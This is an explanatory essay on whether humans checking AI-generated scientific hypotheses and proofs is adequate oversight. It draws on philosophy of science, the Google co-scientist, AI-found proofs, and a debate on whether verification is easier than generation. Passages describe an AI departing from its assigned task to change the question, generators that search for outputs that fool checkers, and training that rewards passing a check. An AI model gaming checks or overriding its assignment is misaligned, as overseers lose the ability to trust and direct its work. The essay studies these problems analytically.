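# Is it enough for humans to check the ideas that AI systems generate?

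## What does it mean to check an idea without having produced it?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose scientific hypotheses as well as analysing data. In a typical arrangement, a biologist who studies liver scarring types a research goal into such a system. The system writes, say, 300 candidate hypotheses about what drives the scarring, criticises and ranks them, and shows the biologist the top five, so nobody reads the other 295. The biologist picks two of the five to test in the laboratory and accepts one.

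In this arrangement the AI system is the generator, which proposes ideas, and the biologist is the checker, who tests them and accepts or rejects them. Verification-only oversight means any arrangement in which an AI system generates the ideas and humans only check them. It appeals because people still decide what counts as knowledge, even if the machine produces ideas faster than they can, or by means they cannot follow. Whether that is enough depends partly on the older question of whether someone can judge an idea properly while knowing little about where it came from. For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science thought it was possible.

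### Discovery and justification

The usual terms for producing and checking an idea come from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) contrasted the way a thinker finds a theorem with the way the thinker presents it to the public. The context of discovery is the process by which someone arrives at an idea. The context of justification consists of the tests, proofs and arguments that show the idea to be well supported. Reichenbach observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps, so he held that a theory of knowledge should examine a "rational reconstruction" of it, an orderly version with the gaps filled in.

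Reichenbach required the reconstruction to stay faithful to what the scientist actually thought, a condition that later users of the distinction often forget. Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, a dissertation on the history of the distinction, points out that a faithful reconstruction may therefore contain unjustified steps, because the philosopher may tidy the argument but may not replace it with a better one. Verification-only oversight needs a looser condition, under which any sound argument for the conclusion is enough. The biologist may well receive a written rationale with each hypothesis, but cannot be sure that the rationale matches the computation that produced the hypothesis.

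In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, whose text first appeared in German in 1934, Popper (1959) distinguished more sharply between having an idea and testing it. He held that how a new idea occurs to someone, whether a musical theme or a scientific theory, is a matter for psychology, and that logic applies only once somebody has stated the idea. The tester then deduces consequences from it and asks whether they are consistent with one another, whether the theory is empirical or merely true by definition, whether it would be an advance on its rivals if it survived, and whether its predictions hold up in experiments and practical applications. The tester can do all this without knowing anything about the theory's author, though a theory that passes has passed only for the time being.

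The stock example is the benzene ring. In a speech at a celebration in Berlin in 1890, the chemist August Kekulé described dozing by the fire years before and seeing atoms twist like snakes, until one snake seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out what would follow if the carbon atoms of benzene formed a closed ring. Hempel, another leading empiricist, used the story in *Scientific Inquiry*, a chapter of his 1966 textbook, to argue that scientists can invent hypotheses as freely as they like without losing objectivity, provided they accept them only after critical scrutiny. Kekulé had said much the same in his speech. In the translation that Today in Science History reproduces, he urges chemists to learn to dream, but not to publish their dreams before "waking understanding" has tested them.

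The work done between Kekulé's dream and his theory is more instructive than the dream. In *It Began with a Daydream*, Rocke, a historian of chemistry, dates the dream to early 1862, if it happened as Kekulé remembered (Hempel dates it to 1865). It was easy to propose a structure for benzene, since the ordinary rules of chemical bonding allow more than 200 ways to join its six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, but it was hard to defend any one of them. In 1862 the evidence was against the ring, because chemists believed they had found two different forms of benzene itself. Work in 1863 and 1864 showed that they were wrong and revealed a new pattern. Swapping one of benzene's hydrogens for another chemical group gave a single compound, while swapping two gave three different compounds.

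A symmetrical ring of six explains those numbers. All six positions are alike, so a single substitute can go in only one kind of place, while two substitutes can sit side by side, one position apart, or opposite each other. Kekulé published the theory in January 1865, leaving out the dream and arguing from the chemistry. Most German chemists soon adopted it, at least as a working convention.

So the case fits the two-context picture fairly well, because a chemist in 1866 could assess the ring without having heard of the snake. But by Kekulé's own chronology, he kept the idea for two years while the accepted facts contradicted it, and the picture has no obvious place for those years.

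### Why only justification seemed open to reason

Bacon, Descartes and Newton claimed to have step-by-step methods for generating truths. Nickles (1998) explains in *Discovery, logic of* that they regarded generation by the correct method as the strongest justification a claim could have. On this older view, people judged whether to believe an idea by asking where it came from. According to Aufrecht's summary, the philosopher Larry Laudan thought the search for such methods lost influence partly because philosophers gave up on the certainty the methods had promised. He thought it also declined because philosophers turned from simple generalisations, such as that gases expand when heated, to elaborate theories that seemed hopeless to generate step by step.

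Hempel argued that there can be no rules for discovering theories, because theories use concepts that don't occur in the data they explain. Galileo knew that a suction pump lifts water no higher than about 34 feet, but no mechanical rule applied to that fact would have produced the idea that air presses down on the water in the well. Without rules of discovery, philosophers had no standard for assessing how a discoverer reached an idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, many empiricists also thought of philosophy as a discipline that sets standards, and a fact about how someone came to have an idea doesn't set one. Ignoring origins also keeps good theories from being rejected because of where they came from. A mystical doctrine about numbers inspired Kepler's work on the planets, but he was still right that their orbits are elliptical. This last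 reason applies equally to AI, since a hypothesis is no worse for having come from a machine.

Hempel acknowledged the limits of testing, though, and his main example shows that a successful prediction supports a hypothesis but does not prove it. Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician at the Vienna General Hospital in the 1840s, came to suspect that doctors and students were giving women in labour childbed fever by carrying matter from corpses on their hands. He made the students wash in chlorinated lime, and mortality in the division fell from 11.4 per cent in 1846 to 1.27 per cent in 1848. Yet the hypothesis was false in its first form, because corpses were not the only source of the fever. Doctors who had just examined a patient with a festering cancer went on to examine twelve other women after only routine washing, and eleven of them died.

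The other limit concerns which facts people collect. Semmelweis had earlier tested the conjecture that a priest's bell was frightening patients into illness. That conjecture gave him a reason to reroute the priest, but no reason to have anyone wash their hands. Hempel argued that data are relevant to a hypothesis, never simply to a problem. The biologist who checks somebody else's list will mostly run the experiments that its top five hypotheses suggest, so whoever wrote the list has also shaped the testing.

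### Pursuit

From the late 1950s some philosophers began to object that reasoning plays a part in discovering ideas as well as in testing them. Norwood Russell Hanson, an American philosopher, separated the reasons for suggesting a hypothesis from the reasons for accepting it. He argued that when surprising facts would be unsurprising if a certain type of hypothesis were true, there is good reason to work out a hypothesis of that type. Critics replied that far too many hypotheses pass this test, and that the pattern applies only once somebody already has the hypothesis in mind. Herbert Simon and colleagues wrote programs that used rules of thumb to search for regularities. One of them, BACON, recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion, although people had first chosen which data to give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers both lines of work. Neither produced a method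 for having good ideas, but they made it hard to maintain that reasoning plays no part before an idea is tested.

Laudan's revision bears most on AI. It separates accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means spending effort on it. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) traces the explicit concept to Ernan McMullin's work of 1976 and Laudan's of 1977. Laudan noticed that a new theory is nearly always less tested than its established rivals, so scientists who worked only on the best-supported theory would never develop a new one. Copernicus is the classic case, which Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, presents as a disagreement about promise. In the early sixteenth century there was no finished sun-centred astronomy to accept, but Copernicus judged that more patching was unlikely to make the earth-centred systems both simpler and more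 accurate, and that a fresh start might do better.

One can also pursue an idea without believing it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) mentions the Ising model of magnetism, which physicists study even though they know it grossly distorts real magnets. Pursuing an idea means stating it precisely, working out its consequences, applying it to new cases and testing it. The idea's pursuitworthiness is how far the knowledge expected from this work outweighs the resources it is expected to take. Somebody has to make that estimate because, as the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote, hypotheses come in a flood, and verifying each one takes a great deal of time, energy and money. An AI system can add three hundred hypotheses in an afternoon without increasing the laboratory's capacity to test them.

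Fischer points out that pursuit fits neither of Reichenbach's contexts. It concerns ideas that are still under development, yet it calls for justification, because somebody has to give reasons for spending the money. A system that cuts three hundred hypotheses to five has done more than generate ideas, but it hasn't established whether any of them are true. If pursuit is a stage of its own, the system has done most of it, and the biologist does the rest by choosing two of the five.

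### How the systems work, and how much of it people can see

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, is a fair example of the idea-generating systems of 2025 and 2026. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. Several agents, which are instances of a language model with different instructions, then take turns. One drafts hypotheses from the published literature. Another reviews them for errors and novelty. A third compares them in pairs, and the winner of each comparison gains points, as in chess ratings. A fourth rewrites and combines the leading hypotheses. The cycle repeats until the scientist receives a ranked list with supporting arguments. Ranking ideas this way requires proxies for qualities such as novelty. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, describe several that a computer can calculate. For example, an idea may count as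 novel because it joins two concepts that have no link in a map of the literature.

It is unclear whether such scores track what scientists care about. Mario Krenn's group asked more than 100 research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society how interesting they found AI-generated ideas. The group now has ratings for over 4,000 ideas and still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. Judging interest is a fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria of success on which experts agree. A crisp task does have such criteria, as when someone checks that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. Measuring whether a compound reduces scarring in a tissue sample is nearly as crisp. In the biologist's arrangement, the system does the fuzzier part before the human has seen anything, and the human does the crisper part at the end.

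The system's part is also hard to inspect. In a 2009 article on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that bear on whether to believe its output. The same system may therefore be less opaque to its engineers than to the biologist, and less opaque next year than now, unless humans are by nature unable to know the process in full. Kathleen Creel, in a 2020 article, distinguished between knowing the algorithm a system follows, how the code carries out that algorithm, and what happened in a particular run. The biologist could have a perfect description of the tournament and still not know why the sixth hypothesis lost to the fifth.

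It can be hard to understand why an AI system's idea works, as well as where it came from. Krenn's programs have designed quantum physics experiments that no physicist had managed to find, and laboratories have built a number of them. The researchers usually need weeks to understand why one of these designs works. Human ideas can be opaque too. Kekulé could not have said where the snake in his dream of benzene's structure came from. The philosopher Eamon Duede holds that opacity does little harm as long as people treat a system's output as a conjecture to test.

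### Three questions in one

Kekulé's ring theory of benzene also changed chemistry's research agenda, and this effect had little to do with whether the theory was true. A research agenda is the set of questions that a person, laboratory or field chooses to work on, with their order and their share of the resources. In April 1865 Kekulé wrote to a former student that the theory was an "inexhaustible treasure trove" and would supply young Germans with dissertation topics. It did, and Rocke reports that so many chemists moved into the field that by the early twentieth century the large majority of known chemical substances belonged to benzene's family.

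Asking whether it is enough for humans to check AI-generated ideas therefore involves at least three questions. The first is whether the accepted claim is true. The biologist's experiment bears directly on that, though Semmelweis's first hypothesis also passed. The second is whether the claim was the right thing to study. The experiment can't answer this, because the answer depends on a comparison with hypotheses that nobody tested and, for the most part, nobody read. The third is who decided. The biologist had the right to refuse all five hypotheses, but the system had composed the list. Economists call the right to decide formal authority, and one party can hold it while another has effective control. A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The drug target could be real, and the laboratory could still have spent three years on it while a better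 one ranked fortieth, below a cut-off that no one there had chosen.

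## Why might checking be enough?

Checking best answers the first of those three questions, whether the accepted claim is true. Eamon Duede defended checking on this point in 2023 while accepting most of what critics say about opacity. Even with all of a deep neural network's weights, people generally can't tell why it gave one answer rather than another. Duede argues that whether this matters depends on how people use the answer. If doctors treat a network's diagnosis as the finding, their grounds for believing it lie partly in workings they can't examine. But if researchers use an output only to decide where to look, and then establish a claim by the ordinary methods of their field, their grounds are the proof or the experiment. Being unable to inspect the network doesn't weaken those grounds.

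Researchers still need a reason to spend time on an AI system's output. Duede thinks a good record on data held back from training is reason enough, because they are only deciding what to pursue. A wrong guess at that stage wastes effort but doesn't add a false claim to accepted science.

### A theorem about knots

Duede's better example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. An invariant of a knot is a quantity that stays the same no matter how one moves or stretches the loop without cutting it. One invariant, the signature, is a whole number that mathematicians calculate by algebra. Others are geometric. For hyperbolic knots, the space around the loop has a natural geometry in which one can measure volumes and lengths. Mathematicians had imagined that the algebraic and geometric invariants might be connected, but nobody had a precise conjecture.

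A team of mathematicians and machine-learning researchers trained a network to predict the signature from a list of geometric invariants. Its accuracy of about 0.78 was far too high for coincidence, so the signature had to be related to the invariants. The team then measured how much a small change in each input affected the network's error, and three inputs stood out. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) adds that the researchers trained a second network on only those three inputs, which confirmed that the three held nearly all the information about the signature.

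The three numbers describe the surface of a tube around the knot. Unrolled, the surface is a parallelogram. One side, λ, is the distance along the knot, and the other, μ, is a complex number (so it counts as two of the three) that describes a trip around it. The rest of the work was human. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, report that they saw a curved pattern when they plotted the signature against the real part of μ. This led them to define a new quantity, the natural slope, which measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle:

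slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Plotted against the slope, the signature σ fell close to a straight line, with the slope roughly equal to 2σ. One knot in their tables has a slope of about −18.6 and a signature of −8. The first conjecture was that the gap between the two quantities is never much larger than the volume of the space around the knot:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

This fitted the data, but it is false. Davies and colleagues showed why by taking a hyperbolic knot and adding q full twists to three of its strands. If the strands all run the same way, the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q, each to within a fixed error. The gap therefore grows with q, while the volume stays below a fixed limit, and no choice of constants can rescue the bound. The repair uses the injectivity radius, inj(K), which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed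 path, as it does after many twists. The theorem they proved is

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c vol(K) / inj(K)³

The proof cuts the space around the knot into tetrahedra, bounds the number needed, and uses them to build a surface with the knot as its edge. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland then gives the knot's signature from that surface. The proof doesn't use the network, so a reader can check every line without trusting machine learning.

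Duede seems right that the inputs were visible from the start, and that the team could have found the same three by trying one combination after another instead of measuring the network's sensitivity to each input. That would answer the objection that the researchers looked inside the network when they took this measurement. The failed conjecture is more instructive. Davies and colleagues note that the injectivity radius is seldom very small in practice, so random samples contain few of the knots that break the first bound. Testing thousands more random knots might have kept confirming the conjecture. The checking worked because the mathematicians set out to build a counterexample and insisted on a proof.

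### Aftershocks, and a model with two parameters

Duede's other example is weaker. In 2018 DeVries and colleagues trained a network to forecast where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen place with aftershocks above a randomly chosen one without. The network scored 0.85, compared with about 0.58 for the standard theory of stress and 0.5 for guessing. The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found that three measures of stress accounted for nearly all of the pattern. According to Duede, the opaque network had given geophysicists good reason to rework their theory, and they could then justify the reworked theory with its own evidence.

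Mignan and Broccardo (2019) replied in *Nature* with *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*. They reproduced the network, which had 13,451 adjustable parameters, and matched its score of 0.85 with a two-parameter model that fits an S-shaped curve to a single measure of stress. They scored slightly higher, 0.86, without calculating stress, using only the distance from the rupture and the average slip of the fault. They also pointed out that several of the researchers behind the network had already reached about 0.85 in 2017 by ranking simple stress measures, without deep learning.

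The reply doesn't refute Duede's principle, and it supports the principle in one respect, since Mignan and Broccardo found the problem using only the data and a simpler model, without interpreting the network. But the example no longer shows what Duede intended. He describes the three stress measures as quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant, although the 2017 paper had already tested and ranked such measures, so the network had not led anyone to them.

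The reply also suggests that opacity can do harm before anyone claims a finding. The network's high score looked like a sign that stress held hidden structure worth a new theory. A two-parameter model gives no such impression, and the version with distance and slip points instead to the long-established statistical rule that aftershocks thin out with distance. The network made one line of work look more promising than it was, even if nobody believed anything false about earthquakes. Duede's argument therefore gives more assurance about what people accept than about what they choose to pursue.

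### A rule, and the fallacy behind it

In *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* (2025), Mizrahi proposes that scientists use black-box AI to generate ideas (the context of discovery) but not to justify them (the context of justification), at least until people can explain how such systems reach their outputs. He offers this as a first guideline, not a full ethics of AI in science.

Mizrahi's main support for it is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether an idea is true by where it came from. The logician Wesley Salmon gave the example of people rejecting relativity because Einstein was Jewish. Mizrahi also cites the philosopher Ronald Giere, who suggested that Reichenbach cared about the two contexts partly because he wanted a theory of knowledge that left no room for "Jewish" and "Aryan" science. People can also commit the fallacy by accepting an idea because of its source,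 and Mizrahi holds that "the computer said so" should carry no weight as a justification.

He concedes that origins sometimes bear on truth, and says that people should then offer the origin as evidence and assess it with the rest of the justification. Dreams fail that assessment because they are not a reliable source of chemistry. An AI system might be more reliable, and a source's reliability can greatly affect how likely a tested hypothesis is to be true. Suppose a laboratory test passes 90 per cent of true hypotheses and 10 per cent of false ones. A hypothesis that passes has a 90 per cent chance of being true if half of the system's hypotheses are true, but only about an 8 per cent chance if one in a hundred is. A checker who knows nothing about the source cannot tell which case applies, because the experiment is the same in both.

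People can count a system's past successes without understanding how it works, but the count is an uncertain guide to how the system will perform in use. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that a good record alone cannot justify relying on a network. Networks that perform equally well on test data can behave very differently in use, and in many fields extreme events are common enough that a test set will miss important ones.

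The rule is hardest to keep where checking every output would defeat the purpose of the system. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million structures, while scientists had determined about 170,000 as of 2020, mostly by experiment. According to *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, most users accept the predicted shapes without testing them and experiment only later, on something else, such as a drug molecule they have designed to fit. These users treat the prediction as a claim about the real protein, which puts it on the justification side of Mizrahi's line.

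*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* argues that predictions like AlphaFold's can be scientific knowledge even if no human has access to the principle behind them. Mizrahi values these predictions but would confine them to the discovery stage of science. Whichever view is right, Duede's defence does not cover most of AlphaFold's 200 million predicted structures, because it applies only when somebody supplies an independent justification, and nobody has done so for those.

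### Proofs that other people rebuilt

A proof suits the defence much better because it contains its whole justification. In the autumn of 2026, outside researchers had the chance to examine and reconstruct the arguments behind two results from AI companies.

The first example concerns two standard problems in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest distance between every two points in a network, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps for n points. Decades of work had produced only marginal savings, and many researchers had adopted the hypotheses that neither exponent could be lowered. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses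 by lowering the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had discovered the central algorithm in a session that ran without human input for 16 million tokens (the word fragments in which such models write).

A specialist can follow the idea. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers and finding only a small share of the entries in the result. Ordinary fast methods compute every entry. The new algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 method and leaves out the operations that are used only for unwanted entries. The proof shows that few operations remain. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried this kind of pruning on other multiplication methods and failed, so they were unusually well placed to judge why it worked here.

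Besides approving the argument, the two researchers simplified and strengthened it and derived a version that answers queries about single entries. They also replaced one of the steps Anthropic had sent them, which linked the central algorithm to an intermediate problem, with links already in the literature. Computer scientists had established those links to show that problems were hard. Each link means that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another, so the new fast method also produced fast algorithms for the linked problems. Much of the case for the new result therefore rests on theorems that people had proved and checked before Claude was involved. The two researchers were not fully independent, though, because Anthropic shared the algorithm with them under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation.

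The second result, on matrix multiplication, drew a wider group. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, measures how the work of multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers grows with n. Researchers outside OpenAI had lowered the upper bound on ω to about 2.3712. OpenAI posted a proof that ω is below 2.258 on 24 September 2026, and a proof that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. The proof of the 9/4 bound used an abstract theory that compares multiplication tasks through numerical invariants. It showed that fast algorithms exist but did not construct one, and it covered only arithmetic with complex numbers.

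Within four weeks Rafael Pass had a different proof. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs explicit algorithms that use only whole-number arithmetic and come as close to the exponent 9/4 as one likes, although they are far too slow for any table of practical size. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) followed on 9 November with a simpler argument that holds in every number system where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. It lists six other papers, besides Pass's, that simplify the proof or extend its consequences.

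The last step of their argument is short enough to give here. Doğan and colleagues define a number that measures how much matrix multiplication one can extract from another task, in this case multiplying two polynomials with a coefficients each. They prove that this number is at least a^(4/3) and at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω), so

a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω)

As a grows, this can hold only if 4/3 is at most 3/ω, which means that ω is at most 9/4. One of their lemmas alone beats the earlier bound of 2.3712. Applied to an example that Volker Strassen published in 1987, it gives 4 ≥ 6^(ω/3), so ω is at most about 2.3211.

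Both proofs keep OpenAI's central construction with polynomials, but they give a new proof that it works and use different techniques for the rest of the argument. A mathematician who completely distrusted OpenAI could still believe the bound because of arguments that OpenAI did not write. This clearly shows that the reasons to believe a result need not depend on where it came from. The rewriting also made the result easier to understand, though it took experts weeks to do this for a single theorem.

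### The bacterial gene transfer test

In biology the independent justification has to come from experiments, and for one test of Google's co-scientist the experiments had already been done. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and colleagues at Imperial College London had studied how the same stretches of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, could turn up in different species of bacteria. cf-PICIs build their own protein shells, but to enter a new cell they also need tails, which they take from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The team had found that cf-PICIs take tails from many kinds of phage, which lets them enter many kinds of host.

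*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched a mechanism the team had not yet published because a patent was pending. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the system received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compares about ten years of laboratory work with two days for the system. This comparison overstates the system's advantage, because the ten years produced the evidence as well as the idea.

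Later reports showed that the answer was close to work already in print. New Scientist reported that the material the researchers supplied included the team's 2023 paper on how these elements steal phage tails. At the time, the team thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. It later discovered that they also pick up tails floating outside. The system may have succeeded partly because it overlooked this supposed restriction, which had held the researchers back. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised that an AI system could combine existing information into new knowledge, and called the Google study "more of a showcase paper".

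This is a reason not to call the idea wholly original, but it barely weakens the case for checking. The hypothesis was right, and the evidence for it did not depend on the system. In one way the evidence was cleaner than usual. The team had finished its experiments before anyone saw the system's list, so the list could not influence which facts people collected.

That also makes the test unrepresentative, because a checker normally has no known answer to compare an idea with. The system's other suggestions come closer to ordinary use. *sparks of original thought*, an online discussion of the test, quotes Penadés as saying that the other four hypotheses all made sense, and that the team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. The match with the unpublished result is little evidence of whether that hypothesis is true, so the team will have to test it in the laboratory.

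### Who chose the question, and who did the checking

People chose the question in both of Duede's examples. The knot researchers set out to find relationships between invariants and decided which invariants to give the network. The earthquake researchers decided to give theirs measures of stress, so distance and slip were overlooked until somebody else tried them. The Imperial team also chose the question it gave the co-scientist. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* describes it as one the team had been pondering for over ten years. In all three cases, people had judged the question worth answering before a system worked on it. Duede explains why the result can be trustworthy, but assumes that somebody sensible has picked the problem.

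The 3SUM result doesn't fit that pattern. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that were secure only if a certain problem was hard. Claude instead developed an algorithm that solves the problem faster than anyone had thought likely. Few computer scientists would have wanted it to keep to the assignment. Still, Claude, rather than a person, made the most important decision in the project, which was to change the question.

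The defence also assumes that checking is separate from generating. Duede's scheme requires researchers to justify the final claim by different means from those that produced it, but AI systems now do part of the checking too, including the reviewing and ranking inside the co-scientist. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues tested what each part of that system contributes in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026), and found, for instance, that giving the reviewing agent web search kept out hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible.

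The main evidence that the co-scientist's ideas improve with more computing comes from 203 research goals, with quality measured by the ratings hypotheses earned in the system's own tournament. Human experts compared its output with that of three other AI models on only 11 goals. They slightly preferred the co-scientist, giving it an average rank of 2.36 out of four, where random ranking would give 2.5. Laboratory experiments on a few of the hypotheses are much stronger evidence, and they are the part of the process that still fits Duede's description.

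In mathematics too, Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to check details throughout their project. Once they had finished the paper, an internal Anthropic model translated its main results into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A reader therefore need not trust the model that wrote the translation, but somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Pass used an OpenAI model extensively to study OpenAI's proof and explore constructions of his own. He had another AI system produce about 3,600 lines of Lean in a single run, and he states that he has not independently verified the code or whether it matches his paper.

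## When is checking an idea easier than producing it?

Having people check ideas saves effort only if checking an idea takes less work than producing it. Computer science has a precise version of this condition. One example is the problem of finding whether any group of numbers in a list of 60 positive and negative whole numbers adds up to exactly zero. Checking a proposed group takes at most 59 additions, but there are more than a billion billion possible groups, so a computer that tried a billion a second would need over 36 years to try them all. Cleverer methods can handle a list of this length, but every known method becomes impractically slow as the list grows.

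NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, some problems are much harder to solve than to check, and people often apply this conclusion to ideas in general.

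However, the evidence only has to exist when the answer is "yes". Nobody knows of a kind of short evidence that would always show that no group in such a list adds up to zero.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the idea that checking is generally easier than solving. NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief that P and NP differ is the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check.

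His counterexample concerns computer programs, some of which eventually halt while others run forever. Anyone can write a program that halts, since a single instruction to print a word is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H could always decide this. Somebody could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H outputs "halts" and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

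Several people replied that the comparison is lopsided because the writer needs only one program that halts, whereas the checker has to handle any program. The writer also gives no reason to believe that the program halts, and such a reason can make checking much easier. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but it is very hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. A checker who is also given the two primes can confirm this quickly.

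Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, defended the usual reading of P and NP with a more general argument. If the question is fixed and any valid kind of proof will do, checking can't be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the supplied proof and run the solver's own method. That doesn't help people who lack the generator's computing power or don't trust its method. They can check an answer easily only when the generator can supply evidence they can assess themselves.

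### The dispute about research

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks checking ideas is much easier than producing them in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new concept without being able to invent one. Physicists needed far less effort to see that general relativity explains the known observations than Einstein needed to devise it. Engineers can test a finished chip that they could not have designed. Christiano admits that the evidence is less objective in fuzzier fields such as philosophy, but he expects the same pattern there, particularly when ideas come with convincing justifications.

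Wentworth replies that in many fields the hard part is knowing what to ask. A customer can see that a program works but not think to ask whether the next programmer could understand or change it. Experts can also miss flaws in work they know how to assess. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake.

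Christiano answered the halting example with an analogy to a pile of sand. Suppose someone asks for a pile more than six inches tall. It is very hard to tell whether a pile of 6.000001 inches is tall enough, but they can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

Wentworth thinks checking works less well if the generator is looking for cases that will fool the checker, because a single successful trick is enough. He argued that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. If missing one meant a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under that penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either. He thinks people can delegate work to AI if they have a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

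He also conceded that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software. But once somebody points out a security hole, other people can usually confirm it, if necessary by attacking the program. He therefore expects people to use AI systems to find flaws in other systems' work, and to check the reported flaws themselves.

This proposal has the same asymmetry as the list of numbers. A reported flaw, like a "yes" answer, comes with evidence, but the claim that no flaws remain does not. One commenter objected that people can repair every flaw an AI system reports and still have no good reason to believe that the work is sound.

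The two also disagreed about how common unrecognisable flaws are. Wentworth observed that people would mostly miss such flaws even if there were many, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano replied that people can look for milder cases, such as flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm. He had looked at entries to a contest for C programs that hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

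The contest is decent evidence for Christiano's narrower claim, that people can confirm a flaw once someone shows it to them. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone will find the flaw in a large body of work. How much that matters depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do. A false drug target may waste a laboratory some months, while a missed error in research on controlling AI systems could be much more serious.

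### How many false ideas get through

Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 hypotheses, of which 1 per cent are true. A check that passes 90 per cent of true hypotheses and 5 per cent of false ones will pass 90 of the 100 true hypotheses and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the hypotheses that pass are true. The table varies the quality of the hypotheses and the false-pass rate, which is the share of false hypotheses that pass.

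| Share of the 10,000 that are true | False-pass rate | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Share of accepted that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 20% | 5% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

Making the check pass fewer false hypotheses helps far more here than making it pass more true ones. If it passed every true hypothesis and still passed 5 per cent of the false ones, the share of passed hypotheses that are true would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent.

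Testing 100,000 hypotheses of the same quality would still give 15 per cent, so volume alone doesn't change these shares. But a generator that produces ten times as many ideas will probably produce a larger proportion of poor ones, and reviewers will have less time for each idea. A laboratory that moves from a few carefully chosen hypotheses to thousands of easily generated ones may therefore drop from the last row of the table to the first without changing its test.

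Training a generator to pass the check makes the problem worse. The 5 per cent figure is specific to the false hypotheses that one generator produces, and some of those pass for reasons unrelated to truth. For instance, a compound might pass an assay that measures light only because the compound glows. Training that rewards passing will reward such compounds along with the ones that work.

Suppose each hypothesis always gets the same verdict, and each round of training doubles the weight of the hypotheses that pass relative to those that fail. After five rounds, about 6,650 of every 10,000 new hypotheses pass, compared with 585 before. The generator looks much better, but only about 1,020 of those 6,650 are true, the same 15 per cent as before. The share of false hypotheses that pass has risen from 5 to 63 per cent, even though the check hasn't changed. This is a fairly favourable case, because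 it assumes the generator doesn't also start producing new kinds of false hypotheses that pass the check.

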